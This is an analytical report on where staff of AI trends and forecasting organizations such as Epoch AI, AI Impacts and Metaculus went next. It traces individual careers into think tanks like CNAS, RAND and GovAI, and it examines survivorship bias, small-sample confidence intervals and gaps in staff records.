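# Career moves from AI trends and forecasting organizations into government, think tanks and AI companies

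## The organizations, the destinations and what counts as a move

A handful of small organizations measure how fast artificial intelligence is improving, or forecast what it will be able to do. Governments, policy institutes and AI companies use their numbers, and some of the people who produce those numbers later go to work for the institutions that use them. It is harder to establish how dependable that route is, and how many years it takes, than the well-known cases suggest. None of the organizations appears to publish a full account of where its former staff went, so the record has to come from staff lists, announcements and biographies written for other purposes.

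### Where people start

A trends organization is a group whose main product is data on AI progress, such as the computing power companies use to train their models, the cost of training and the models' scores on standard tests. Epoch AI, a nonprofit based in San Francisco, is the clearest example. Its main database covers more than 3,200 machine learning systems going back to 1950 and tracks their size, cost, hardware and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them). Epoch AI estimates from such records that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that pace, training compute grows 125-fold in three years, which matters to anyone drafting a rule that applies above a fixed amount of compute.

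In a November 2026 report included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organization's work and found that none met its standard for an employee. Epoch AI (2026) reported that in 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million, 70% more than the year before.

AI Impacts, another trends organization, is best known for surveying AI researchers about what they expect. Its largest survey, from October 2023, collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the team had grown from two to seven full-time staff in a year. By late 2026 AI Impacts listed one researcher and two support staff, one of them a freelance contractor. People leave a shrinking group whether or not other employers are eager to hire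 them, so moves by former AI Impacts staff don't necessarily show strong demand for them.

A forecasting platform collects probability forecasts from many people and scores them once the outcome is known. Metaculus, which began in 2015, posts questions about future events, combines the answers into a community prediction and keeps each participant's track record. It also sells the work of its best participants, whom it calls Pro Forecasters. Metaculus had them forecast a season of respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, revise their estimates as avian influenza and measles spread, and send the agency monthly reports.

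Metaculus itself is a small company, with 32 employees in late 2025 according to Built In's *Metaculus*, an entry on a job-listing site. Its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to newcomers and offers $5,000 in prizes, and a recent round drew hundreds of entrants. Almost none of these entrants work for Metaculus, which causes much confusion about "former Metaculus people."

The last kind of starting point is the think-tank data team, which builds a policy institute's datasets. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has one of these teams and, according to its *Who We Are*, nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, researchers gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 organizations that had won at least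 one and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned enterprises and research institutions with long military ties still led.

Part of the job is translating between coders and policy analysts. In 2025, CSET advertised for a Data Research Analyst with three to five years of relevant experience, some of it with Python and the database language SQL, and requested a writing sample, ideally on policy. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people, 12 of them in data, survey or software jobs. Seven others were non-resident fellows or affiliates, so those 12 made up about a quarter of the resident staff.

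### Where they go

Four kinds of employer recur as destinations.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AISI's *Careers*, its staff get access to several leading models before release. An institute that tests models one at a time might want people who can tell whether a result matches the expected trend or is well above it, and AISI already publishes its own trends report.

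National security think tanks such as CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) write for officials about chips, export controls and military AI. They might want staff from trends organizations because their arguments rely on compute and capability figures that few of their own analysts can produce. Caleb Withers, a research associate at CNAS, told Epoch AI that its analysis had helped him describe key trends accurately in his policy reports. In autumn 2026, CSET was looking for someone to lead a new team on frontier AI.

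Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their policy teams deal with governments on the company's behalf and might want someone whose numbers officials already trust. There is some evidence of that trust, since Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit, told Epoch AI that people from all camps in Washington's federal policy circles rely on its work. There is less evidence that policy teams in particular want forecasting and trend-analysis skills. Google DeepMind and Epoch AI developed a method that puts scores from different benchmarks on a common scale, but Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described the company using it to understand its internal models, which is research rather than policy work.

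Startups mostly sell forecasts made by AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* dates the first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup to September 2026. These companies might want people who can write questions with unambiguous outcomes and score the answers, but a good personal forecasting record probably matters less to them than it would have two years ago. FutureSearch's chief executive was previously chief technology officer at Metaculus.

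An organization can want Epoch AI's data without wanting to hire its staff. Epoch AI carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, advising AISI and the EU AI Office among others, and its *Support us* also lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as paying partners. A client that can buy the analysis has less reason to hire the analyst, though the contact may also be how clients and analysts meet.

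### What counts as a move

A direct move is a change of main employer from a trends organization, forecasting platform or think-tank data team to one of the four destinations, with no other employer in between. A move is still direct if the person spends a few months without a job in between. In an indirect move, the person works for one or more other employers in between, for instance spending two years at a university. A joint role is a post at a trends organization held alongside a main job elsewhere. The main employer is the one that the person or the employer describes as such or, if neither does, the one that provides the full-time job.

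Some institutions are both origins and destinations. CSET has a data team and is also a think tank that hires analysts. RAND, one of the largest think tanks, runs a forecasting platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER). A data analyst at CSET who becomes a research fellow there has changed jobs but not employers, which does not count as a move. Nor does a month spent by an Epoch AI researcher on a government contract. Someone who leaves for a university or a grantmaker and stays there has left, but has not reached any of the four destinations.

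Three hard cases test these definitions:

- Lennart Heim was one of the seven founders of Epoch AI, but Epoch AI describes his primary role as researcher at RAND, so his was a joint role and his work at RAND is not a move.
- Peter Wildeford forecasts for Metaculus as a Pro while his main work is at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank he co-founded, so he has not moved from the platform to the think tank.
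- A staff member who becomes an unpaid adviser has left the staff, but has moved only on taking a main job at one of the destinations; the nearest real case is the first director of analysis at CSET, now a non-resident senior scholar there.

The rule about forecasters excludes many people because forecasting can take only a few hours a month. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* asks its paid forecasters for eight to ten. Someone can also work for one platform and compete on another. According to the Federation of American Scientists' biography *Molly Hickman*, Hickman is a technical product manager at Metaculus and ranks fifth on the RAND platform's all-time leaderboard. Only her Metaculus job counts as a starting point for a move.

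### What the evidence can show

Staff lists are the most useful source because they include people who never became well known. They show who belonged to an organization on one date, but rarely what those people did next. For example, CSET keeps pages for its alumni, but its page *Alexandra Vreeman*, on a former external affairs specialist, lists the posts she held before CSET and none after it.

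Lists of former staff can also be incomplete. AI Impacts names 18 past contributors, but its list omits both the operations lead whose hiring Stewart and Grace announced in 2022 and Stephen Thomas, whom Grace and colleagues credit to AI Impacts in their survey paper. The list may also include people who were never employees, since "contributor" is a broader term than "employee".

The results also depend on which staff are included. Epoch AI's website listed 22 staff in March 2026, with the board and advisers listed separately. Ten of the 22 had titles in research, research engineering or data. The others ran the organization, built its software and website, or worked in design, communications and operations. Never moving into AI policy is not a failure for a web developer, but excluding such people after their later jobs are public makes the route look better than it was.

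Employers' announcements and people's own biographies name the next job, which the lists don't. They establish that a particular move happened, and whoever wrote them often had direct knowledge of it. But both are selective. Employers announce the hires they want noticed. Biographies tend to leave out short or unsuccessful jobs, so a move that looks direct may have had another job in between.

Hiring records include job advertisements, which indicate what employers ask for but not whom they hire, and applicant counts, which indicate how many people compete. For example, Epoch AI's open roles in December 2026 include an engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks, which is close to what a safety institute does.

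Fellowship reports describe fixed-term posts meant to bring people into a field. The 2025 annual report of GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers a year in which it hosted cohorts in both Washington and London for the first time. Such reports can cover everyone in an intake, including those who did not succeed, which biographies cannot. But an intake mixes people from many backgrounds, few of them from trends organizations, and the publisher is reporting to its donors.

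Dates are the weakest part of the record. Epoch AI gives its founding year as 2022 in *For press* and as 2021 in a summary of its datasets. Someone seems to have since updated the biographies in the 2022 founding announcement, so they don't show when Heim's job at RAND began. Two staff lists from two years apart can only narrow a departure to that two-year period.

### Why the successful cases mislead

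The easiest evidence to find is about people who made the move, but judging a route only by them is survivorship bias. A roster follow-up involves looking up everyone on an earlier staff list. Suppose a trends organization had 20 people on its staff list in 2022. A roster follow-up in 2026 would cover all 20.

| Situation in 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| At a safety institute, think tank, frontier lab policy team or startup | 5 |
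| Still at the organization | 9 |
| Left for some other kind of work | 4 |
| Left, not traced | 2 |

Of the 20 people on the full list from the trends organization, 5 (25%) moved into AI policy. The share could be as high as 35% if the two people whom nobody could trace also did so without leaving a public record. A reader who works backwards from the biographies of people in AI policy sees only the five who moved, so the route seems to work every time.

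The share also depends on the denominator. Among the 11 people who left, it is about 45% (5 of 11) and at most 64%. That figure is more relevant to someone who has already decided to leave, while the share of all 20 is more relevant to someone considering a first job at the organization. Some of the nine who stayed may still move later.

Real rosters are hardly bigger than this invented one. Epoch AI has 21 staff, AI Impacts had seven in 2022, Metaculus has 32, and CSET has 12 data, survey and software staff. That makes 72 people, counted at different dates. Among Epoch AI's seven founders, one person's choice of job changes the result by 14 percentage points.

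## What became of the early staff of Epoch AI and AI Impacts

Epoch AI named seven founders when it launched in 2022, and AI Impacts named seven full-time staff that December. The tables below show what each Epoch AI founder was doing in late 2026. They track each of the AI Impacts staff until mid-2023, and only the total number of staff after that.

### The founders of Epoch AI

Epoch AI's founding team was Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. The group started under Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that received and managed its money as its fiscal sponsor.

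The seven names are a sound starting point, but the biographies beneath them are not, because Epoch AI kept rewriting them. An older version, from when the organization called itself Epoch, has twelve biographies, half of them for people outside the founding seven, and lists Heim's main job as being at GovAI. The current version lists his main job as being at RAND and still has Besiroglu as associate director, a post he has since left. Reading the current text as a record of 2022 would put Heim at RAND more than a year too early, since RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* dates his time there from January 2024 to December 2025.

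Three founders were still at Epoch AI in the week around December 1, 2026. Sevilla was chief executive (Epoch AI, *Jaime Sevilla*), Ho was a senior researcher (Epoch AI, *Anson Ho*), and Roldán was a software engineer who looked after the website and helped researchers with programming (Epoch AI, *Edu Roldán*). In March 2026, Epoch AI had listed Sevilla as executive director and Ho as a researcher.

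Some of what Ho now writes could have come from a think tank. In October 2026 he and Cheryl Wu reported that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. In August he and three co-authors argued that US statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country, which makes economic growth look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it is. Work like this can reach officials without its author changing jobs, so a count of career moves leaves it out.

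Pablo Villalobos left Epoch AI for GovAI, a policy research group. GovAI's page *Pablo Villalobos* lists him as a research scholar who works on threat modeling, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and by what steps. Going by his biography, he appears to have moved directly from Epoch AI, where he studied the scaling of language models and algorithmic improvement. He was still writing reports for Epoch AI in August 2024 and was no longer on its staff list by March 2026. He isn't among the 11 research scholars GovAI named as joining during 2025, so he probably arrived in the first half of 2026.

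Two founders of Epoch AI left to start new organizations. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, in 2023, and Besiroglu co-founded the startup Mechanize in 2025 with two other Epoch AI researchers. Besiroglu is also the only founder whose Epoch AI biography mentions working for a government. He consulted for the British government and led strategy at Metaculus before Epoch AI, so a follow-up that starts in 2022 misses both jobs.

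Heim is hard to classify. His post at Epoch AI was a joint role, and since leaving RAND he has described himself as an independent researcher who advises governments and AI companies. This report lists him under "other" because advising a government is different from working for one.

| Founder | Latest position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Chief executive, Epoch AI | Stayed |
| Anson Ho | Senior researcher, Epoch AI | Stayed |
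| Edu Roldán | Software engineer, Epoch AI | Stayed |
| Pablo Villalobos | Research scholar, GovAI | Think tank or policy group |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founder, Mechanize | Startup or new organization |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Co-founder, Apollo Research | Startup or new organization |
| Lennart Heim | Independent researcher | Other |

Three of the seven early staff stayed and four left. None ended up in government or at a frontier lab, and all seven were traced. For Besiroglu and Hobbhahn, the table lists the organization each founded, regardless of their current title there.

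None of Epoch AI's founders has taken a job at a frontier lab, which is a little surprising given the organization's close ties to OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to write 300 mathematics questions for the FrontierMath benchmark. In a January 2025 clarification, Besiroglu and Sevilla said that OpenAI owned the questions and could see the statements and solutions, apart from a set of 50 held back.

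The number of founders working at a think tank depends on the date. In late 2026 it is one if GovAI counts as a think tank, and none if only national security think tanks count, since GovAI does much less on defense than CSET or CNAS. In mid-2025 the one founder at a think tank was Heim, who was then at RAND. Two founders have held a think tank job at some point, either while at Epoch AI or afterwards. A follow-up at a single date misses any job that began and ended between the two lists.

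The twelve biographies in the older announcement include six people who were not founders: a research manager, three staff researchers, a research fellow and a technical adviser. Only one of the six, the researcher Ben Cottier, was on the staff list in March 2026. Including the founders, four of 13 people remained. The older announcement is undated but probably comes from 2023, since it lists Heim as still at GovAI and includes researchers who were publishing with Epoch AI that spring. This suggests that most of the research team left within about three years, while the organization was growing.

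### The 2022 staff of AI Impacts

Most of AI Impacts' staff in 2022 were new. Only Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa were already there at the start of the year, and they swapped some duties during it, so that Korzekwa became director while Grace led the research and kept a veto over decisions. The other five were chosen from more than 250 applicants, though Jeffrey Heninger's hiring was not quite complete when Stewart and Grace published their review of the year. This count leaves out six interns who worked there between May and September, because a summer internship isn't a main job.

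In a short newsletter about the spring of 2023, AI Impacts mentioned six of the seven as active. It left out Aysja Johnson, who may still have been on the staff.

| Person | Job in December 2022 | Work in 2022 | Work in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace | Lead researcher | Survey of machine learning experts | Article in *TIME*; report on the survey |
| Rick Korzekwa | Director | Running the organization | Submissions to two federal offices |
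| Elizabeth Santos | Operations lead | Database of prizes for inventions | Contact for funders |
| Harlan Stewart | Research assistant | Case study of Alexander Fleming's warnings about antibiotic resistance | Case study of environmental standards; federal submissions |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | Research analyst | Review of US opinion polls on AI | Ways of judging AI labs' safety practices; survey report |
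| Aysja Johnson | Research analyst | Reviews of honeybee and ant cognition | Not mentioned |
| Jeffrey Heninger | Research analyst, hiring in progress | History of altitude records | Case study of medical ethics boards; federal submissions |

The table ends in mid-2023, so it doesn't include anyone's outcome for late 2026. These missing outcomes differ from "not traced", which means that a search failed to find the person.

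AI Impacts' work differed greatly from what Epoch AI's founders were doing. Comparing the cognitive abilities of ants and honeybees takes careful reading of a scattered literature, but a safety institute seems less likely to hire someone for that skill than for experience estimating training compute. The team moved closer to policy in spring 2023, when Korzekwa, Stewart and Heninger answered requests for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, and from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone may answer such a request, so the submissions are evidence of interest in policy but not much evidence of contact with officials.

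Money was short from the start. The investor Jaan Tallinn had just given AI Impacts $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given it $364,893 for three months of support. A third grant, from the FTX Future Fund for the 2022 survey, never came because the fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. In December 2022 AI Impacts had about $662,000, which Stewart and Grace expected to last five to eight months, implying spending of $83,000 to $132,000 a month. They were looking for another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023.

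After more than tripling in size, AI Impacts had enough money to last until sometime between late May and late August 2023. In its spring newsletter it was still asking for funds for both 2023 and 2024. It must have found some, because that October, after the money from 2022 should have run out, it ran its largest survey, which is also its best-known work. The survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 738 experts in the 2022 survey.

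By late 2026 AI Impacts had only one researcher and two support staff, so at most three of the seven were still there. Six of the seven had been researchers or the director, so at least five had left unless some of those six took support jobs.

Epoch AI also kept three of its original seven, so the two organizations' departure rates could easily be similar. But the reasons for leaving may be quite different, because staff at AI Impacts in 2023 could see that their salaries depended on a grant that had not arrived.

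### What a count of zero can prove

None of Epoch AI's seven founders was in government in late 2026, but seven people are far too few to show that staff of trends organizations rarely move into government.

Suppose that some fixed share *p* of people like these enter government within about four years, and that each person's outcome is independent of the others. The chance that none of *n* people does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, a list of seven people will contain no government employee 48% of the time. If *p* is 20%, that still happens 21% of the time. To find the largest share that is reasonably compatible with a count of zero, set the chance equal to 2.5%, which is what a two-sided 95% interval leaves in each tail, and solve for *p*:

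*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For seven people, the upper limit is about 41%, so the data are compatible with anything from nobody taking the route to two in five people taking it. The same method, known as the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the following ranges for the other outcomes.

| Outcome for Epoch AI's founders | People | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 3 of 7 | 43% | 10% to 82% |
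| Startup or new organization | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4% to 71% |
| Think tank or policy group | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |
| Other | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |
| Government | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 41% |
| Frontier lab | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 41% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the outcomes is very weak evidence of the order of the true rates. Two founders started organizations and none joined a government, but the true rate of joining a government could be higher than that of starting an organization.

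Leaving out Heim, because Epoch AI was never his main employer, raises the limit for government from 41% to 46%. The effect of adding the seven AI Impacts staff depends on where they went. If none of them entered government either, the limit for all fourteen is 23%. With one government employee among the fourteen it is 34%, and with two it is 43%, which is higher than the 41% for Epoch AI alone.

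Even a complete record of fourteen people would leave a wide range for the share who move into government. It would take about 35 people, none of them in government, to bring the upper limit down to 10%, and 72 to bring it down to 5%. The four starting organizations counted earlier have 72 such staff in total, so their entire present workforce is only just large enough to show that a route is rare, and every one of them would have to be followed for several years.

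The formula also gives too narrow an interval, because the fourteen people did not make their choices independently and so provide less information than fourteen strangers would. Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize together, so their three departures were close to a single decision. At AI Impacts, a shortage of money affected everyone at the same time. The two organizations are also connected. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu used the AI Impacts survey in an Epoch AI report, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of AI Impacts, was an adviser to Epoch AI in 2026.

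These fourteen people are also not a random sample of those who measure or forecast AI, because they are the ones whose names happened to appear in announcements in 2022. Half are founders, who have their own reasons to stay or the confidence to start something else. In the wider Epoch AI group, three of the seven founders remained in March 2026, compared with one of the six others. This is consistent with founders staying longer, but two of the six were a fellow and an adviser who may never have been regular staff. Most of the AI Impacts half were in their first year on the job. Someone joining Epoch AI in 2026 enters a larger organization with better-known data.

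There was no safety institute in 2022. The British one dates from November 2023, so for more than a year after Epoch AI's launch, its founders could not have moved into the kind of government job that would suit them best. Hobbhahn had already left by then to start Apollo Research. A four-year follow-up therefore covers about three years in which early staff could have joined a safety institute, and less for some people.

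### The AI Watch database

The obvious source for a larger sample is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice develops to track people and organizations concerned with AI safety. Vipul Naik and Mati Roy have paid for part of the work. At its last update, in June 2024, it listed 9,061 positions at 155 organizations. Rice presents it as a sociological record, and including a person is not a judgment on whether their work makes AI safer.

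Missing dates limit what the 9,061 positions can show about how long people stayed and where they went next. Of these positions, 6,172 (68%) have no end date and 1,109 have no start date. A missing end date can mean that the person is still in the job or that nobody recorded when they left, and a follow-up needs to distinguish between the two.

Using only the 2,889 positions with an end date would not help much, because it would drop everyone still in post, including those who have stayed longest, and make the average stay look shorter than it is. Rice acknowledges the gap, noting that the table of dates will become useful only in the future. The classification of positions by subject is even less complete, with 8,928 of them marked "unknown", so nobody could use it to separate policy jobs from engineering ones.

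Of the fourteen people on the two rosters, only Grace and Besiroglu appear in the database's table of 199 people with positions at two or more organizations. Besiroglu's second organization is listed as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center where he worked before Epoch AI, and his time at Metaculus is missing. The table omits Heim, although by June 2024 he had held posts at both GovAI and RAND. It also omits Hobbhahn, a year after he co-founded Apollo Research. The table therefore shows no departures among Epoch AI's founders, although at least two had already taken a main job elsewhere.

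The table also misses moves from AI Impacts. It lists seven people with a position there, and most of their other positions are at neighboring nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. Only Paul Christiano, who has ten organizations listed, has a frontier lab among them, OpenAI. Kokotajlo also went on to work at OpenAI, but the table lists him only at AI Impacts and the Effective Altruism Foundation. The contributors' choice of which jobs to enter in the table partly explains why people from AI Impacts appear to move among nonprofits and rarely reach a company.

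A reader could also make the opposite error and count a move that never happened. The table lists Epoch alongside Anthropic and OpenAI for Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, but gives no dates. Someone searching for people with positions at both a trends organization and a frontier lab might therefore assume she moved from one to the other. She co-founded Anthropic in 2021, a year before Epoch AI announced itself, so whatever her position at Epoch was, it can't have led her to Anthropic.

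Coverage also declines in Rice's table, from 931 positions starting in 2021 to 717 in 2022, 534 in 2023 and only 32 in the first half of 2024. AI safety organizations were hiring more people over that period, so the decline must reflect slower data entry. Rice explains that the current funding goes mostly toward updating organizations already in the database, plus a few new ones. The database is therefore thinnest just after the first safety institutes opened in the last weeks of 2023, when trends researchers first had somewhere in government to go.

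## Moves into think tanks and policy research groups

Employers' pages document some of the moves that AI Watch misses. James Sanders and Robi Rahman left Epoch AI for policy organizations. Lennart Heim combined work at Epoch AI with policy research and later led a team at RAND. Juan Cambeiro, an analyst at Metaculus, became a fellow at a Washington think tank. Pablo Villalobos, the Epoch AI founder now at GovAI, brings the total to five people. Only Sanders went straight from a trends organization to a national security think tank.

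### James Sanders

CNAS announced on December 18, 2025 that it had hired Sanders as a research associate. According to CNAS (2025), he had studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure at Epoch AI and worked as a quantitative trader at Susquehanna International Group. CNAS doesn't say when he was a trader, but it says he "joins from" Epoch AI, so this counts as a direct move.

CNAS took on three people at once to expand its multiyear AI Security and Stability Initiative. In the previous year, the initiative had produced reports on chip smuggling to China, partnerships to build AI computing capacity abroad, AI-enabled cyber weapons and military autonomous systems. Research on the first two subjects requires knowing how many advanced chips exist and where they are, which is close to what Sanders had studied.

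Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, said the three newcomers brought "high-level government experience, advanced quantitative analysis, and substantive expertise." He didn't say who brought what, but the quantitative analysis is almost certainly Sanders's, since Daniel Remler came from the State Department and Liam Epstein from a master's degree at Cambridge. Chilukuri could have meant Sanders's work at Epoch AI, in trading or both.

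Announcements like this one can leave jobs out. CNAS's *Liam Epstein* mentions research fellowships at Cambridge and at Convergence Analysis, where Epstein worked on compute governance (regulating AI by controlling computing power), but the December announcement omits both. CNAS's *James Sanders* lists the same two jobs as the announcement and adds a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Rice University.

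### Robi Rahman

At Epoch AI, Rahman built the database of AI models, machine learning hardware and GPU clusters (the large groups of chips that companies use to train models). He also investigated what models cost and how companies develop them. He then took up similar work as a data scientist on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, where he tracks "the inputs and development of advanced AI systems," according to MIRI's *Robi Rahman*.

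MIRI gives no dates. A later version of MIRI's *Robi Rahman* lists him as a senior data scientist and leaves the rest of the description unchanged, so he has been promoted, or at least given a more senior title, since arriving. Neither he nor Sanders is among the 22 staff in Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, so he had left Epoch AI by March 2026.

MIRI hasn't publicly explained why it hired him. Its short biography of him covers his current work, then the Epoch AI database, his contributions to the Stanford AI Index (a yearly statistical report on AI), and his master's degree in data science from Harvard. His knowledge of where the large computing clusters are would clearly be useful to a team that studies how governments could regulate AI.

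MIRI is only partly a policy organization. It is best known for research on how to keep very capable AI under control, and it isn't a national security think tank. Rahman's move there, like Villalobos's move to GovAI, therefore counts only under a broad definition of a think tank.

### Lennart Heim

Heim is harder to follow, because he held several posts at once and many of the pages about him are out of date.

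He began as a volunteer forecaster. He told RAND that he attended a workshop on calibration, the skill of matching one's confidence to how often one is right, and practiced on questions such as how many cows there are on the planet. He then joined CSET-Foretell, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. As one of its "forecasting ambassadors," he met with a group every two weeks to forecast together, and he eventually became one of its Pro Forecasters.

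When Epoch AI launched in 2022, Heim was its strategy specialist. Epoch described the job as identifying what its findings meant for strategy and policy, to help people working on AI governance. His main job was at GovAI. He is listed there first as a research affiliate in the biography *Lennart Heim* on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and then as the research fellow in charge of compute governance in Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*.

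Before joining RAND, Heim discussed this kind of work in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin asked him whether governments could practically stop people from amassing large amounts of computing power. Heim called it an open question but was somewhat hopeful, because the rules would concern orders of more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, which few people place.

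Lennart Heim worked at RAND as an associate information scientist from January 2024 to December 2025. He led its AI and compute work from April 2024, according to *Lennart Heim* on The Org, a site that publishes company organization charts. He was also a professor at RAND's graduate school, where he taught a class on AI governance, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*.

His main employer therefore changed from one policy group, GovAI, to another, RAND. He had a second job at Epoch AI while he worked at GovAI.

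Heim now works independently in Washington on semiconductors and AI policy, and was still deciding what to do next when he last updated his biography. He remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI. Just Security and GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page still list him at RAND, but RAND's more current *Staff* page doesn't include him among the eight people who lead the center where he worked.

### Forecasters who reached think tanks

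According to the résumé on his website, Cambeiro started as a biosciences analyst at the forecasting platform Metaculus in March 2020, overseeing its forecasts on COVID-19 and biosecurity, and became a superforecaster for Good Judgment in January 2021. In June 2022 he became a biosecurity fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank concerned with science and innovation policy. He was still doing all three jobs remotely when he wrote the résumé.

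The overlap makes this a poor example of a direct move. His résumé doesn't show which of the three jobs was his main one, and IFP may have been a side job to Metaculus. IFP's *Juan Cambeiro* now calls him a former fellow, without saying when he left. It does show that IFP cared about his forecasting, because it reports that he had placed first in several COVID forecasting efforts, including a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

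Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a group that publishes papers on subjects such as AI-enabled coups. She was already working in AI governance when she helped write a report on AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast. She worked on the report as a contractor, so her career isn't an example of a move from a forecasting organization to a think tank. Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* lists three years of contract work on AI governance for Open Philanthropy and Blueprint Biosecurity, and before that a job as project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute.

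Good Judgment and the Stanford AI Index appear in these careers only as side work. Cambeiro forecast for Good Judgment while working at Metaculus, and Rahman is a contributor to the AI Index. These cases provide little evidence about what happens to people who work full-time for either organization.

### Seniority on arrival

CNAS is the best place to compare ranks because several people who work on AI there have published both their titles and their previous jobs.

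| Person | Came from | Title at CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Remler | Three years at the US State Department | Senior fellow |
| Janet Egan | Director in the Australian prime minister's department | Senior fellow |
| James Sanders | Epoch AI, trading | Research associate |
| Caleb Withers | Policy analyst in New Zealand's government, master's degree | Research assistant, later research associate |
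| Liam Epstein | Research fellowships, master's degree | Research assistant |

Both senior fellows had held positions of responsibility in government. Remler led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology and co-wrote its first strategy on technology diplomacy. Egan's report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes her background and covers the compute partnerships that CNAS had been studying. Sanders had no comparable experience, and CNAS gave him a much more junior position.

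Sanders started at CNAS as a research associate, a rank that Withers had worked up to by 2025. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Withers had a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown and had worked for several New Zealand government departments. Even so, he was still a research assistant in May 2023, when CNAS listed a press article that quoted him. Sanders had a bachelor's degree and no publicly listed policy job, which suggests that CNAS treated his experience at Epoch AI and in trading as worth roughly one grade. Demand for people who understand AI also rose between 2023 and 2025, so someone with the same background might have started lower two years earlier.

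Job titles are a weaker guide to seniority outside CNAS. Heim ran the compute research at RAND, taught at the graduate school and had already been a senior research fellow at GovAI, yet his rank at RAND sounds junior, especially beside that of the center's founding director, who is a principal researcher. Villalobos joined GovAI as a research scholar, a common title for newcomers there. Cambeiro was a fellow at IFP, whose page describes him as studying for a master's in public health, so the title means something very different there than at CNAS.

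It is just as hard to judge how senior someone was at the organization they left. In 2022 Epoch AI offered $60,000 for entry-level jobs and $80,000 for senior ones. With such a small gap in pay, a think tank wouldn't have learned much from a senior title at Epoch AI.

On this evidence, someone who leaves a trends organization for a think tank will probably join at a junior or middle rank. Heim joined at a higher rank, but he had built a second career in policy while at Epoch AI.

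### How far the work changed

Rahman kept doing much the same work for a different employer. Heim's work also changed little, since he had been interpreting compute figures for policymakers before he joined RAND.

Sanders had to learn a different kind of writing. Epoch AI mostly publishes estimates, whereas Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, said the new hires would help it "deliver actionable recommendations to policymakers." By the time The Dispatch, a news outlet, covered President Trump's plan to sell AI chips to China, Sanders was giving opinions on policy, and CNAS reports that he told the outlet that selling this many chips would pose a substantial threat. An infrastructure researcher could estimate how much computing power the chips would add in China, but calling that a threat requires a view about what China would do with it. CNAS describes his subject in almost the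 same words as Egan's, so he seems to have joined an existing line of work.

Cambeiro's work changed most, though his subject was still infectious disease. At Metaculus he oversaw forecasts and models. At IFP he wrote a long report on making buildings more resistant to pathogens, for which he read dozens of research articles and interviewed experts.

### Did the trends work cause the moves?

A think tank might hire someone from a trends organization because of what they learned or published there, or the person may already have had policy contacts or skills that would have led to a similar job anyway. Biographies help distinguish these explanations because they give some idea of the order of events.

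Much of Heim's think tank and policy work came before Epoch AI. He was among the forecasters on CSET's former platform who foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Epoch AI announced its launch later that year. His undated OECD biography, which seems to be the earliest, already mentions work in think tanks and nonprofits on threats from emerging technologies. The Org also lists a research fellowship with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

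He continued his policy work while at Epoch AI. GovAI's list of his publications includes responses to the British government's review of its future computing needs, and to the same two US federal offices that AI Impacts wrote to in spring 2023. He also proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check who their largest customers are, as banks do. By January 2024, RAND could judge him on years of policy writing about compute. His role at Epoch AI was also to explain the policy implications, so Epoch AI seems to have recruited him partly for his existing contacts and interests.

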